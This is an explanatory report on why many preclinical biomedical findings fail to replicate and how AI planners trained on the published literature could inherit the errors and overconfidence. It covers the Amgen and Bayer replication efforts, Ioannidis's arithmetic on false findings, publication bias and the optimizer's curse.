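# Irreproducible biomedical findings and AI systems that learn biology from published papers

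## What it means to learn biology from published papers

AI developers train large language models on vast amounts of text, including papers in which biologists report experiments and draw conclusions about how cells, animals or diseases work. Researchers now use these models to propose hypotheses, pick drug targets and plan experiments. Much of this work is in preclinical research, the laboratory studies of cells and animals that come before trials in people. When other scientists repeat preclinical experiments, many of the original findings don't hold up or the effects are smaller. A model that learned biology from the papers may therefore have learned their mistakes too, and may base its plans on them.

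The systems discussed here are literature-trained, meaning that they have learned biology mainly from the text of published papers, with no raw data and no experiments of their own. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes agentic scientific systems, which search the literature, run code and write reports without necessarily interacting with the physical world, from self-driving laboratories, which choose experiments, run them and learn from the results. Unlike a system that only reads, a self-driving laboratory has at least some chance of discovering through its experiments that a published claim is false.

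### How a model comes to hold a causal claim

A causal claim is a statement that changing one thing changes another, such as "blocking protein A slows tumour growth". Language models pick up such claims while learning to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. For example, training adjusts a model's internal numbers until "cancer" becomes a likely continuation of "smoking causes lung". After a very large number of these adjustments, the model encodes a good deal about what causes what. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on using a language model to choose experiments, describes the result as absorbed habits of scientific writing, which match real causes because the writers understood those causes. If the writers were wrong about a cause, the model absorbs their error too.

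Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, studied this process directly in small open models whose training text is public. In one of these training sets, "smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times and the reverse, "lung cancer causes smoking", 99 times. Across many such pairs, the models answered more accurately when the correct version occurred more often. Nobody can count every paraphrase of a real claim, so the team also invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words ("blaonge", "goloneke") and planted them in training documents up to 1,000 times each. Accuracy again rose with the count. When the team added reversed or negated versions, the model's confidence in the correct one fell. These were small models and mostly everyday claims, so the strength of the effect in a current model reading biology is unknown. But the models'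 answers depended on how often a claim was stated, and a literature can state the result of one experiment many times.

A claim that a model has learned in this way also affects its answers to other questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 machine-written documents that all assumed a falsehood, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model's answers mostly followed the falsehood even in tasks that depended on it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Warning the model that its recent training contained something false, and asking it to reason from first principles, changed little. The training worked less well for blatant falsehoods. A model that had learned an inverse-cube law of gravity used it in physics problems but flagged it as false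 when asked to criticise a text containing it.

A mistaken claim about an obscure protein is probably more like the claim about cake than the one about gravity, because little general knowledge contradicts it. The comparison is limited because the documents in that experiment all agreed with each other, while papers about a protein seldom do.

### World models and planners

A world model is what a system has learned about how the world works, which it uses to predict what an action would cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out alternatives on it before acting. Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that models which predict text word by word lack them in principle. Zhu (2026),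 in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term broadly, for any learned representation of an environment that supports prediction or decisions, and that definition is enough here. If asked what happens to a disease when a drug blocks a certain protein, a language model will give an answer that a person or program can act on.

A planner is a system that chooses actions by using its world model to predict their outcomes. In the common scheme that Zhu describes, it predicts where each candidate sequence of actions leads and picks the one whose predicted end is closest to the goal. It then carries out only the first action, observes what happened, and plans again. These observations keep prediction errors from accumulating. A robot arm gets a new observation many times a second, whereas a drug programme may wait months for one and rely on predictions in the meantime.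 A new drug is also an unfamiliar intervention almost by definition, and Zhu adds that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions under such interventions.

### A plan made of five claims

Suppose a planner has the task of finding a treatment for worn knee cartilage. From the literature it settles on an invented protein, K, and an invented compound, C. The plan works only if all of these claims are true:

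1. Protein K drives the loss of cartilage in the disease.
2. Compound C blocks protein K.
3. Compound C, injected into the knee, reaches the cartilage in a sufficient amount and stays there long enough.
4. Blocking K in a living joint slows the loss of cartilage.
5. Patients who lose cartilage more slowly have less pain and move better.

Drug developers think in similar chains. *RNA therapeutics in rheumatoid arthritis, systemic lupus erythematosus, and systemic sclerosis* recommends checking in turn whether a drug reaches the tissue, binds its target, changes the surrounding biochemistry, produces a response in the organ, and benefits the patient, so that developers can tell where a failure arose. *Contemporary Molecular Analyses of Malignant Tumors for Precision Treatment* summarises the GOT-IT guidelines for choosing drug targets, which include assessing the causal link between target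 and disease.

Any of the five can be false while the others are true. For example, K might start the damage in a young joint but play no part by the time the knee hurts. K would then drive the disease, but blocking it would not help patients.

Overconfidence in individual claims also compounds when a plan depends on several of them. If a plan needs five claims to be true, a planner that gives each a 95% chance will put the chance of all five at 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the right figure for each is 80%, the chance is about 33%, so overestimating each claim by 15 percentage points more than doubles the estimate for the plan. This arithmetic treats the claims as independent, which they often are not, since several may rest on work with the same cells.

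### Data, result and claim

Suppose the statement that blocking K slows cartilage loss in a living joint comes from a mouse experiment. The raw data are a thickness reading for every animal, the microscope images from which someone took the readings, and a notebook entry about two mice that died early. The reported result is the authors' summary of those data, for example that cartilage was 30% thicker in treated mice after eight weeks. The general claim that follows, "K is a driver of cartilage loss and a promising target in osteoarthritis", omits the species, strain and age of the animals, and the dose.

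A system trained on text has the best access to a paper's general claim, which appears in the title and abstract and which other authors repeat in their introductions and reviews. It has only partial access to the reported results, because authors present many of them as images. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments, compared 158 effects with the originals. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that 41 of them were based on a representative image or something similar instead of a number. Newer models can also process images, but authors choose which image to present as representative. The raw data mostly stay in the laboratory, and some original authors did not share them even when the project's teams wrote to them.

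Extracting a claim from a paper can also lose the experimental conditions behind it. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, used software to pull about 36,000 statements on drugs and gene activity out of 12,260 breast-cancer papers. The software searched for the names of two common cell lines but did not otherwise try to identify which cells an experiment had used, because that detail often sits far from the sentence about the drug. People who checked 43 of the statements against the papers found the extraction mostly accurate, but in two cases the paper had reported the effect as not significant, and in one the effect appeared in a figure but not in the text. Today's language models can read a whole paper and will often recover the cell line, but they cannot recover details that the paper omits.

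### Significance, effect size and power

Suppose the mouse experiment used ten treated animals and ten untreated ones. Mice vary, so the two groups would differ a little even if compound C had no effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the compound did nothing. By convention, scientists call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false, though it is easy to misread it that way. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes frequent misuse of both the p-value and the threshold.

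Effect size is how large the difference is. With enough mice, even a difference too small to help any patient will be statistically significant. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. It rises with the number of animals and the size of the effect.

Suppose C truly thickens cartilage by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual mice differ). With ten mice per group, the usual test detects this effect less than one time in five. The result is significant only when the measured difference is at least roughly 0.94 standard deviations, nearly double the true effect. So the small experiments that reach significance overestimate the effect, even when everyone is honest and every calculation is right. A planner that takes the published number at face value will expect about twice the benefit that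 C can deliver.

### Repeating an experiment

Direct replication means repeating an experiment to collect new data, using methods as close to the original as possible. For the knee plan, another laboratory would use the same strain of mouse, give the same dose of C and measure the cartilage in the same way. *Making sense of replications* (Nosek and Errington, 2017) points out that no repetition is exact. The second team repeats whatever people currently believe matters, so the experiment also tests that belief.

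Conceptual replication means testing the same claim with a different method. For example, a team might delete the gene for K from mice instead of using compound C. This can catch errors that direct replication cannot. If C also blocks a second protein, and that protein causes the effect, the original mouse experiment will give the same result every time anyone repeats it, even though the claim about K is false.

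A finding is robust when it holds as cells, reagents or laboratory conditions change within reason. If C protects cartilage cells from one donor, a test of robustness would use cells from another donor or C from a different supplier. In a column, the president of the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) called this systematic replication and insisted that it answers a separate question from whether the first team reported its experiment accurately. A finding can be correct in nerve cells and fail in connective tissue. *What is replication?* makes a related complaint that scientists often run conceptual replications so that a success would raise their confidence in a claim, while a failure would merely mark the claim's limits and hardly count against it.

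"Reproducible" is the most confusing term in this literature because sources define it differently. For the National Academies, a result is reproducible if the same data and code give the same numbers again. Roper and colleagues use the word for a new experiment in the same cell line that agrees with the published statement, and *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* uses it for agreement between a study and its replications. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) calls the situation "kind of a mess". The Center added to the confusion by running "Reproducibility Projects" that collected new data. It now reserves "robustness" for different analyses of the same data, whereas this report calls a finding "robust" if it holds when cells, reagents or conditions change. In the rest of this report, a finding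 "replicates" when a new experiment confirms it, and a "reanalysis" is a new analysis of the original data. "Reproducible" appears only in quotations and in the names of other people's projects.

### The question

Some causal claims in the literature are false, and others are true but too strong or too broad. One question is whether a planner trained on the literature inherits these errors by giving each claim its published confidence and effect size. Another is whether anything other than new experiments can remove the errors it inherits. Possible methods include comparing papers, checking their statistics, and consulting lists of cell lines known to be mislabelled. These methods might help even if the planner does inherit errors, because a system might absorb an error in training and still find grounds to doubt it when reading the paper's methods.

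One view is that the published record is too unreliable to plan from. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) comes close to this view, arguing that AI systems inherit a literature short of negative results and then amplify its bias. Others hold that failed replications mostly reveal unrecorded conditions, so the original findings stand within limits. A third view is that a capable reader can correct for the errors by working out from the papers themselves how much to believe each claim.

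## The view that the published record is too unreliable to plan from

Drug companies have based plans on published biology for decades, and they lose money when the biology is wrong. Amgen and Bayer repeated published experiments before committing to new projects, then reported how rarely the results held up. Their reports are the best-known evidence that the published record is too unreliable to plan from. People who hold this view also use statistics to explain why false findings get published, and arithmetic to assess plans that depend on several uncertain findings.

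### What Amgen and Bayer found

Over about a decade, scientists in Amgen's blood and cancer department tried to confirm published findings before pursuing the research further. Begley, who had headed the department, and Ellis reported the results for 53 studies they called "landmark" in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (2012). The team confirmed the findings of six, or 11%. It had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, such as a new way to attack a tumour, and knew from the start that some might fail.

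When a result failed, the team tried to contact the original authors, exchange reagents with them and repeat the experiment under their direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. Begley and Ellis don't describe rechecking the findings that were confirmed on the first attempt. If the team rechecked only the failures, the procedure gave weak papers extra chances to pass and should have raised the share of findings confirmed.

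Begley (2014), in *The Industry Experience Attempting to Validate Published Data*, a set of slides for the US president's science advisers, listed several kinds of failure. Some of the original investigators could not repeat their own result in their own laboratory with their own reagents. In other cases the specific result held but the general finding did not, or the authors had reported a single experiment unrepresentative of the rest of their data. Begley blamed sloppiness, exaggeration and desperation, and said he was not talking about fraud. He didn't say in the slides how many papers were in each category. That omission matters because a planner should treat a result that nobody can obtain differently from one that is merely narrow.

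Begley and Ellis report that some of the papers that failed to replicate had led to hundreds of further publications, which built on parts of the original observation without testing whether it was true. Some had also led to clinical trials, so patients probably took treatments that had little chance of working. Steckler (2015), in *Preclinical data reproducibility for R&D*, reads the Amgen report as a hint that the papers that failed had more impact than the ones that held up, perhaps because surprising results go to the most prominent journals. If repetition makes a literature-trained system more confident in a claim, as it did in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, hundreds of follow-up papers could raise its confidence without adding any evidence for the claim.

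Bayer's scientists had published a similar account in 2011. They sent a questionnaire to colleagues who had worked on early drug projects over the previous four years, asking how the published data behind each project compared with the company's own results. Twenty-three laboratory heads answered for 67 projects, 47 of them in cancer and the others in women's health and cardiovascular disease. The published data agreed completely with Bayer's in about 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, inconsistencies delayed the work considerably or, more often, ended the project. Some of these attempts had taken three or four full-time staff six to twelve months.

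Bayer also found no significant relation between whether a finding held up and the rank of the journal, the number of papers on the drug target, or the number of independent groups that wrote those papers. With 67 projects, it could easily have missed a modest relation. Still, a reader with no laboratory tends to trust a claim when several groups in good journals agree on it, and that rule of thumb did not visibly help at Bayer.

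### Objections to the company reports

Neither Amgen nor Bayer said which papers it had tested. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (2014) notes that neither company disclosed which effects it had examined, how it had sampled them, its methods or its data. According to Begley's slides, one reason was that the original investigators often made Amgen sign a confidentiality agreement before they would exchange reagents or let its scientists into their laboratories. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether Amgen's experiments were better than the ones they contradicted. Bayer's scientists conceded that their own results might fail in other laboratories. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which worked in the open, was partly a response to this secrecy.

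The papers were also a selective sample. Amgen chose them for novelty, and a surprising claim is more likely to be wrong than one that fits established knowledge. So the 11% does not describe biology papers in general, and it should not be applied to well-established findings, such as that insulin lowers blood sugar. (Even if the 53 papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around six successes would run from about 4% to 23%.) But this objection is weaker when the literature is used for planning, because a system that searches it for new drug targets will pick out new and exciting claims, much as Amgen did.

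A harder problem is that the Amgen team's standard for confirmation mixed direct replication with a test of robustness. Begley and Ellis say that the team also tested findings in other cells or animals, because a drug programme needs a finding that holds beyond the narrow setting that was enough for publication. A result that appeared in the original mice but not in a second strain could therefore count as a failure even though the original paper was accurate. In *Managing risks in drug discovery*, Kannt and Wieland (2016) treat unreliable papers as one business risk among many. They warn that such failure rates should be taken with "a grain of salt" because "reproducibility" has no settled definition.

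The distinction between a false finding and a true but narrow one hardly mattered to the company, since it could not sell a drug that worked in only one strain of mouse. It matters more for judging the published record, because a planner can use a narrow finding if its limits are known. Two details suggest that narrowness does not explain all the failures. At Bayer, changing the cell line or the type of test did not decide the outcome. Findings that held also carried over to other models, and the rest failed even when staff copied the published procedure exactly. At Amgen, some original authors could not reproduce their findings in their own laboratories. Without counts, neither detail shows what share of the failures were false findings. The companies' reports are much stronger evidence that published claims make poor starting points than that the claims are untrue.

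### Three failures that Amgen described in full

In 2016 Amgen published three papers reporting failed confirmations, with their data, in an online channel that Bruce Alberts, a biochemist, and Alexander Kamb, of Amgen, had opened for such work. Alberts and Kamb (2016) argued in *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data* that writers, reviewers and editors all prefer a good story, so failures to confirm reach other scientists much less often than the positive results they contradict. The three papers show what a failure can consist of, but they concern obesity and brain disease. The 53 landmark papers were about cancer, so the 47 that failed remain unnamed.

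In 2012 two papers reported that mice without the gene for GPR21, a receptor protein, handled sugar better on a fatty diet and were leaner or resisted obesity. That made the protein a candidate target for diabetes drugs. Both papers used mice grown from stem cells that came from the same supplier. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *GPR21 KO mice demonstrate no resistance to high fat diet induced obesity*, noticed that the gene lies inside another gene, *Rabgap1*, and found that the supplier's method of deleting the GPR21 gene had disturbed *Rabgap1* too. They bred new mice with a much smaller deletion, of 29 DNA letters, which left *Rabgap1* alone. Seventeen of these mice and 17 normal littermates ate a high-fat diet for 15 weeks, and the two groups did not differ in weight, blood sugar or insulin. The team did not measure the GPR21 protein. This is a clear case of shared error, a fault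 common to several papers that makes their agreement weak evidence. A direct replication with the supplier's mice would probably have appeared to confirm the claim again.

The case of USP14 is less clear-cut. USP14 is an enzyme that works on the proteasome, the machinery that breaks down unwanted proteins in cells. A 2010 paper in *Nature* reported that USP14 slows the breakdown of tau and TDP-43, two proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease and in the nerve disease ALS, and that a compound called IU1 speeds it up by blocking the enzyme. Ortuno, Carlisle and Miller (2016), in *Does inactivation of USP14 enhance degradation of proteasomal substrates*, made human cells produce tau or TDP-43 together with either working USP14 or a disabled version. If the claim was right, cells with the disabled version should have contained less tau and TDP-43, but the levels were the same. Cutting the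 cells' own USP14 by 50–75% did not lower tau either. They did not test IU1, and they list their use of a different DNA carrier to get the genes into the cells among the possible reasons for the disagreement.

Later work has partly supported the original claim. According to *Ubiquitin signalling in neurodegeneration*, a 2021 review, more potent relatives of IU1 sped up the breakdown of tau in nerve cells. *Molecular Symphony of Mitophagy*, a 2025 review, describes the 2010 results in its passage on USP14 inhibitors and calls the approach promising, but does not mention Amgen's failure to reproduce them. The reviewers may well be right about the drugs, but someone who learned about USP14 from that passage would not know that anyone had disputed the claim.

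The third paper dealt with bexarotene, a drug that had reportedly cleared more than half of the amyloid plaque from the brains of mice within 72 hours. Wang, Wen and Wood (2016), in *Effect of LXR/RXR agonism on brain and CSF Aβ40 levels in rats*, gave it to ordinary rats for three or seven days. The drug raised the protein APOE in the spinal fluid, as theory predicted, but did not change the level of amyloid-β 40, a common form of the protein that builds up into plaque. A comparison drug cut that level by about 70%, so the measurement could detect a drop. Wang and colleagues describe the study as a test of robustness, not an attempt to replicate any single study. By then doctors had tried bexarotene on patients. Cummings, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Double-blind, placebo-controlled, proof-of-concept trial of bexarotene*, gave 20 people with Alzheimer's disease the drug or a placebo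 for four weeks. The main result was negative, though there were weak signs of lower amyloid in patients who lacked one risk gene.

A score of "not confirmed" would cover three different situations. In one case the effect was real but scientists had credited it to the wrong gene, in another the dispute is still open, and in the third the finding may hold in some animals but not others.

### Why false findings get into print

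None of this needs fraud or even carelessness. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed how a field of honest scientists can publish mostly false findings if it tests many unlikely ideas with small experiments. His measure is the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of findings reported as positive that are true. It depends on three quantities. R is the prior odds, the number of true hypotheses for each false one among those that scientists test. The other two are the significance threshold α, usually 0.05, and statistical power, which Ioannidis writes as 1 − β. Then

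PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

For example, suppose scientists test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so that R is 1:10. With power of 0.5, they detect 50 of the true ones. With a threshold of 0.05, they also get a significant result for 50 of the false ones. Half of the 100 positive findings are therefore wrong, even though the threshold lets only 5% of false hypotheses pass, because false hypotheses outnumber true ones ten to one.

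Ioannidis then adds bias, u, which he defines as the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but end up reported as one anyway. A scientist might drop two awkward animals, try a second statistical test or write up only the outcome that worked. With bias the formula becomes

PPV = ((1 − β)R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

If u is 0.2, a fifth of the 50 missed true hypotheses turn into positive findings, which adds 10. A fifth of the 950 false hypotheses that correctly tested negative do the same, which adds 190. The literature then contains 60 true findings and 240 false ones, a PPV of 0.20.

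The result also depends on statistical power and on how many teams test the same idea. All rows below start from the same 100 true and 1,000 false hypotheses.

| Conditions | True findings | False findings | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.5, no bias | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Power 0.5, bias 0.2 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Power 0.2, no bias | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Power 0.2, bias 0.2 | 36 | 240 | 13% |
| Ten teams test each hypothesis, power 0.5, no bias, one positive result is enough | 100 | 401 | 20% |

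The rows with power of 0.2 are plausible. The knee experiment described earlier, with ten mice per group and a true effect of half a standard deviation, had slightly lower power than that. Groups of that size are normal in some fields. *Effect size and statistical power in the rodent fear conditioning literature* (2018) found that most rodent fear conditioning experiments used 8 to 12 animals per group. The last row represents a popular topic on which ten laboratories work honestly, nine find nothing and move on, and the tenth publishes.

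Bias limits how much bigger experiments can help. Even with perfect power and a threshold so strict that chance never produces a false positive, the formula reduces to R/(R + u), which here is 0.1/0.3, or one in three.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) criticised the argument in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*. They agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called the "proof" that most published findings are false partly circular, because the model assumes so much bias that hardly any study could provide strong evidence. Ioannidis (2007) answered in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* that the PPV in his own examples ranges from 0.1% to 85%, and that it probably stays below half for most small or non-randomised research even with no bias. The 85% is for a large randomised trial that starts from even odds with a bias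 of 0.1.

Another complaint is that real effects vary in size rather than being simply present or absent. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated literatures with effects of all sizes and counted only those above a minimum as true. When they kept Ioannidis's assumptions about bias and prior odds, the positive predictive values (PPVs) were close to his and often slightly lower. They also found that the conditions that produce false findings exaggerate published effects and sometimes reverse their sign.

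The values of R and u in the example above are assumed, not measured. Ioannidis's worked scenarios cover clinical trials, epidemiology and large searches through genes, but not ordinary mouse experiments. A laboratory that tests an idea because five earlier results point to it may start from odds far better than 1:10. The formula shows that a literature can be mostly false without anything unusual happening, but it cannot show that this is true of preclinical biology. It also leaves out an error that matters to a planner, which is drawing a false causal claim from a true statistical finding. The original GPR21 mice did handle sugar better, but the causal claim about the gene was false, and more statistical power would not have exposed the error.

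The Amgen figure is a confirmation rate, although people often quote it as if it were a PPV. In the example with bias, an unbiased laboratory that repeated all 300 published findings with power of 0.5 would confirm 30 of the 60 true ones and, by chance, 12 of the 240 false ones. That is 42 out of 300, or 14%, close to Amgen's 11%. But the PPV is 20%, and half of the true findings would fail the repeat.

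In the same calculation, 71% of the 42 findings confirmed by an independent repeat are true, compared with 20% before the repeat. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) makes the same point more generally, though it also cites a survey in which only six of 166 gene–disease associations studied at least three times replicated consistently. The argument for replication is hard to reconcile with Bayer's experience. If several groups reporting on a target had each tested it independently and without bias, their agreement should have been a strong sign of truth, and Bayer should have had a fair chance of seeing that even in 67 projects. One explanation is that the groups were not really independent, because they shared materials, as in the GPR21 papers, or because those that found nothing did not publish.

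### The results that nobody published

Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to get published more often than negative ones, leaves a gap that reading more papers cannot fill. Wieschowski, Biernot and colleagues (2019), in *Publication rates in animal research*, followed up 210 approved plans for animal studies at two German university medical centres. Two-thirds led to a publication of some kind, or 58% if doctoral theses are excluded. These figures alone do not prove bias. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) points out that some animals are used in pilot studies or to try out a new technique, which can explain their absence from journals without any bias.

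The published results are more telling. In the same review, only 1.2% of 525 publications on treatments for stroke in animals had no statistically significant finding. It is hard to believe that almost every team that tested a treatment found something. Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010), in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement of Efficacy*, estimated that the absence of unpublished studies makes the treatments look about 30% more effective than they are. *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* (2013) examined 160 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, and found more significant results among the component studies than was plausible. Only eight of the 160 had a significant overall result, more than 500 animals and no sign of bias.

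The pattern is not the same everywhere. Of the 336 published experiments that the review of fear conditioning classified, 177 had found no significant effect. Perhaps authors are willing to publish a null result when the same paper also reports a positive one. A system trained on whole papers would be exposed to those null results, whereas one trained mostly on abstracts might not be. Neither would be exposed to studies that were never published.

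### What a chain of claims does to these odds

The knee plan described earlier depended on five claims. If each has a 50% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A planner that assumes 90% when the true figure is 50% will overestimate its plan's chance of working by a factor of about 19.

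Better evidence on one claim hardly improves the plan's chances. Proving beyond doubt that protein K drives the disease would raise them from 3% to 6%. For the plan to have an even chance, each of the five claims would need a probability of about 87%, which is above the 85% that Ioannidis gives for a finding from a large, well-run clinical trial.

The calculation is too pessimistic in two respects. First, if careful work on K supports several of the claims, they will tend to be true together. In the extreme case, where all five are true or all five are false, the plan's chance is 50% rather than 3%. Second, some claims are easier to check than others. A chemist can test whether compound C blocks K in a test tube, and an assistant can measure how much of it reaches cartilage, long before anyone has to rely on the claim that patients will feel better.

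A project can be worth starting even if it will probably fail. Kannt and Wieland put the share of drug discovery projects that never lead to an approved product above 99%, so companies routinely start projects with less than a 3% chance of success. They can do this because a rare success pays for many failures and because they can stop projects early. Unreliable papers are also only one cause of those failures. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Kannt and Wieland attribute this rise partly to stricter regulators, slow bureaucracy and the difficulty of improving on good older drugs.

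The harm comes from acting on 59% when the true figure is 3%. A company that believed the higher figure might reasonably order large quantities of the compound and book a clinical trial. One that believed the lower figure would first look for the cheapest experiment that could rule out the plan. Kannt and Wieland recommend such "No-Go" experiments, which are designed to show that the idea is wrong, and they call it mandatory to repeat the crucial published studies before a long programme. Bayer's scientists drew much the same lesson. Both they and Amgen's team kept using the literature for ideas but stopped relying on it for facts, which is a milder position than the view they inspired.

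Too much distrust would also do harm. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical cancer research as a whole to a diagnostic machine that selects which ideas should go forward to trials. Many of the ideas it selects do not hold up, but they consider it an open question how the machine handles the real effects it rejects. A planner that discarded every unconfirmed claim would never pursue a false one, but it would also never find a new drug among them.

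### The optimizer's curse

In practice, the planner compares many plans, and choosing the one that looks best adds another error, even if every estimate is unbiased. The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero. The estimates of their values are right on average but carry random noise with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will be, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above zero. Whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by this much, even though no single estimate was biased. The bias comes from selecting the highest estimate, because an option is more likely to rank first if chance made its estimate too high.

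The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, since the best one then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for options whose true values lie at increasing distances from each other. With a gap of one standard deviation the chooser picks the right option 73% of the time and still overestimates it by 0.54. With a gap of two, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (An error in their simulation had led the original paper to print 0.22 and 0.05, so the effect is considerably more stubborn than they first reported.)

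The more options are compared, the more the best-looking one is likely to be overestimated. The best-looking of 100 worthless options appears about 2.5 standard deviations of noise above zero, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. When a laboratory compares ten treated mice with ten untreated ones, the noise in the measured difference is about 0.45 times the standard deviation among individual mice. If scientists tested 100 useless compounds this way, the best would seem to thicken cartilage by about 1.1 of these standard deviations, above the significance threshold of about 0.94 for groups of this size. A program that can read every paper on cartilage will compare many more candidates than a human team could, so it will be more exposed to this error unless it corrects for the selection.

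Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse does not mean the optimizer chooses badly. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the best-looking option is still the best bet, although its expected payoff is overestimated. But the evidence for different drug targets is rarely equally noisy, so the choice itself can be wrong. Suppose one compound thickens cartilage by 0.6 standard deviations, as several large experiments have accurately measured, and twenty others do nothing but have each been tested once, in ten treated and ten untreated mice. The largest estimated effect among the twenty will be about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so a planner that ranks compounds by their published effects will usually prefer a useless one because its estimate is noisier.

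### Correcting the curse, and where the correction would come from

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy when they described the problem, and Gelman and two colleagues independently reached a similar one. Before looking at the evidence for any one option, the planner should set a prior for how good options of this kind usually are. It should then combine the prior with each estimate using Bayes' rule, which gives the prior more weight when the estimate is noisier.

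In the simplest case the prior is a bell curve centred on zero. If the true values of the options have a standard deviation of τ and the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of σ, the corrected value is the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). For 100 worthless options τ is zero, so every estimate correctly shrinks to zero. If the options vary as much as the noise does, the factor is one half. The best of 100 will then have an estimate of about 3.5σ, which the correction reduces to 1.8σ, the average true value of such a winner. The correction also changes the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. In the example with the twenty useless compounds, a prior with τ of 0.3 shrinks the apparent gain of 0.8 from a single small experiment to about 0.3, while the accurately measured 0.6 barely changes, so the planner now chooses the compound that works.

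All this depends on the prior being roughly right. Suppose the true values vary only half as much as the noise, but the planner assumes that they vary equally. The best of 100 results will look about 2.8 noise standard deviations above average. The textbook correction will reduce that estimate to 1.4, but the true value will average 0.6, so the corrected estimate will still be more than twice too high.

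Publication bias does the most harm when a planner learns its prior about cartilage drugs from the record of earlier ones, which is the obvious source. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 useless compounds in small groups of mice. By chance, about 25 show a significant benefit, and the laboratories publish only those. A planner that reads the literature finds 25 compounds with an average benefit of roughly one standard deviation and concludes that compounds of this kind generally work. It will be right to shrink new results, but it will shrink them towards one standard deviation instead of zero. If a new compound shows only a weak benefit, the planner might even adjust its estimate upwards.

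Real literatures are not this bad, because some compounds work and some null results appear. Statistical methods, such as those behind the 30% estimate for stroke, can also be used to guess at the missing studies, though imperfectly. A planner would need a set of claims that somebody chose without regard to their results and then tested, with all the outcomes on record. Drug companies probably hold the largest collections of such outcomes. *Publication Bias in Laboratory Animal Research* surveyed 454 Dutch animal researchers, who guessed on average that about half of all animal experiments get published. The 21 who worked for profit-making organisations guessed 10%. These figures are only opinions, but they fit the behaviour of Amgen and Bayer, which each released a percentage and withheld the individual cases.

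A planner could use those percentages as a rough prior and discount every new target accordingly. Its average confidence would then be closer to the truth than if it believed every claim. But the discount would lower its confidence in all claims of the same kind by the same factor, so their ranking would not change. If one in five claims is sound, the planner would still have to find out which ones are.

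## The view that failed replications mostly show unstated conditions

Some laboratory scientists think it is usually a mistake to treat a failed replication as a sign that the original claim was false, as a planner does when it lowers its confidence in new claims because Amgen and Bayer confirmed so few. In their view, most findings are true under certain conditions, and authors leave some of these out of their papers, often because nobody knows that they matter. A team that cannot repeat a result may have changed one of the conditions without noticing, or may lack the skill the experiment demands.

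### The defence of the original authors

Mina Bissell, a biologist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, argued for this view in *The risks of the replication drive* (2013), a commentary in *Nature*. Her group grows breast cells in three-dimensional cultures, and its members often need months, or even a year, to repeat some of the group's own experiments, even with the original researchers there to advise them. When members cannot repeat an earlier result at first, she writes, they have always succeeded eventually, given time and attention to the conditions. An outside team might give up after six months and report a failure, which could scare others away from a promising line of research and cause the original scientists to lose their funding and reputation.

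Bissell thinks the problem has grown. Twenty years earlier, most biologists used ready-made growth media and simple cells from chickens and mice. Many now use human cell lines that react to tiny changes in their surroundings and keep changing as they divide. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible research just not reproducible* (2017) puts more weight on skill, arguing that some techniques take years to perfect, so a failed replication may reflect the replicator's lack of skill more than a flaw in the original work.

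Much of what a skilled experimenter knows is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down. Some of it circulates as advice. *Cell membrane rupture*, a study of plastic culture flasks, mentions a long-held belief that a laboratory should never switch flask manufacturers. The belief seems to have some basis, because the force of an ordinary rinse burst more cells in some brands than in others.

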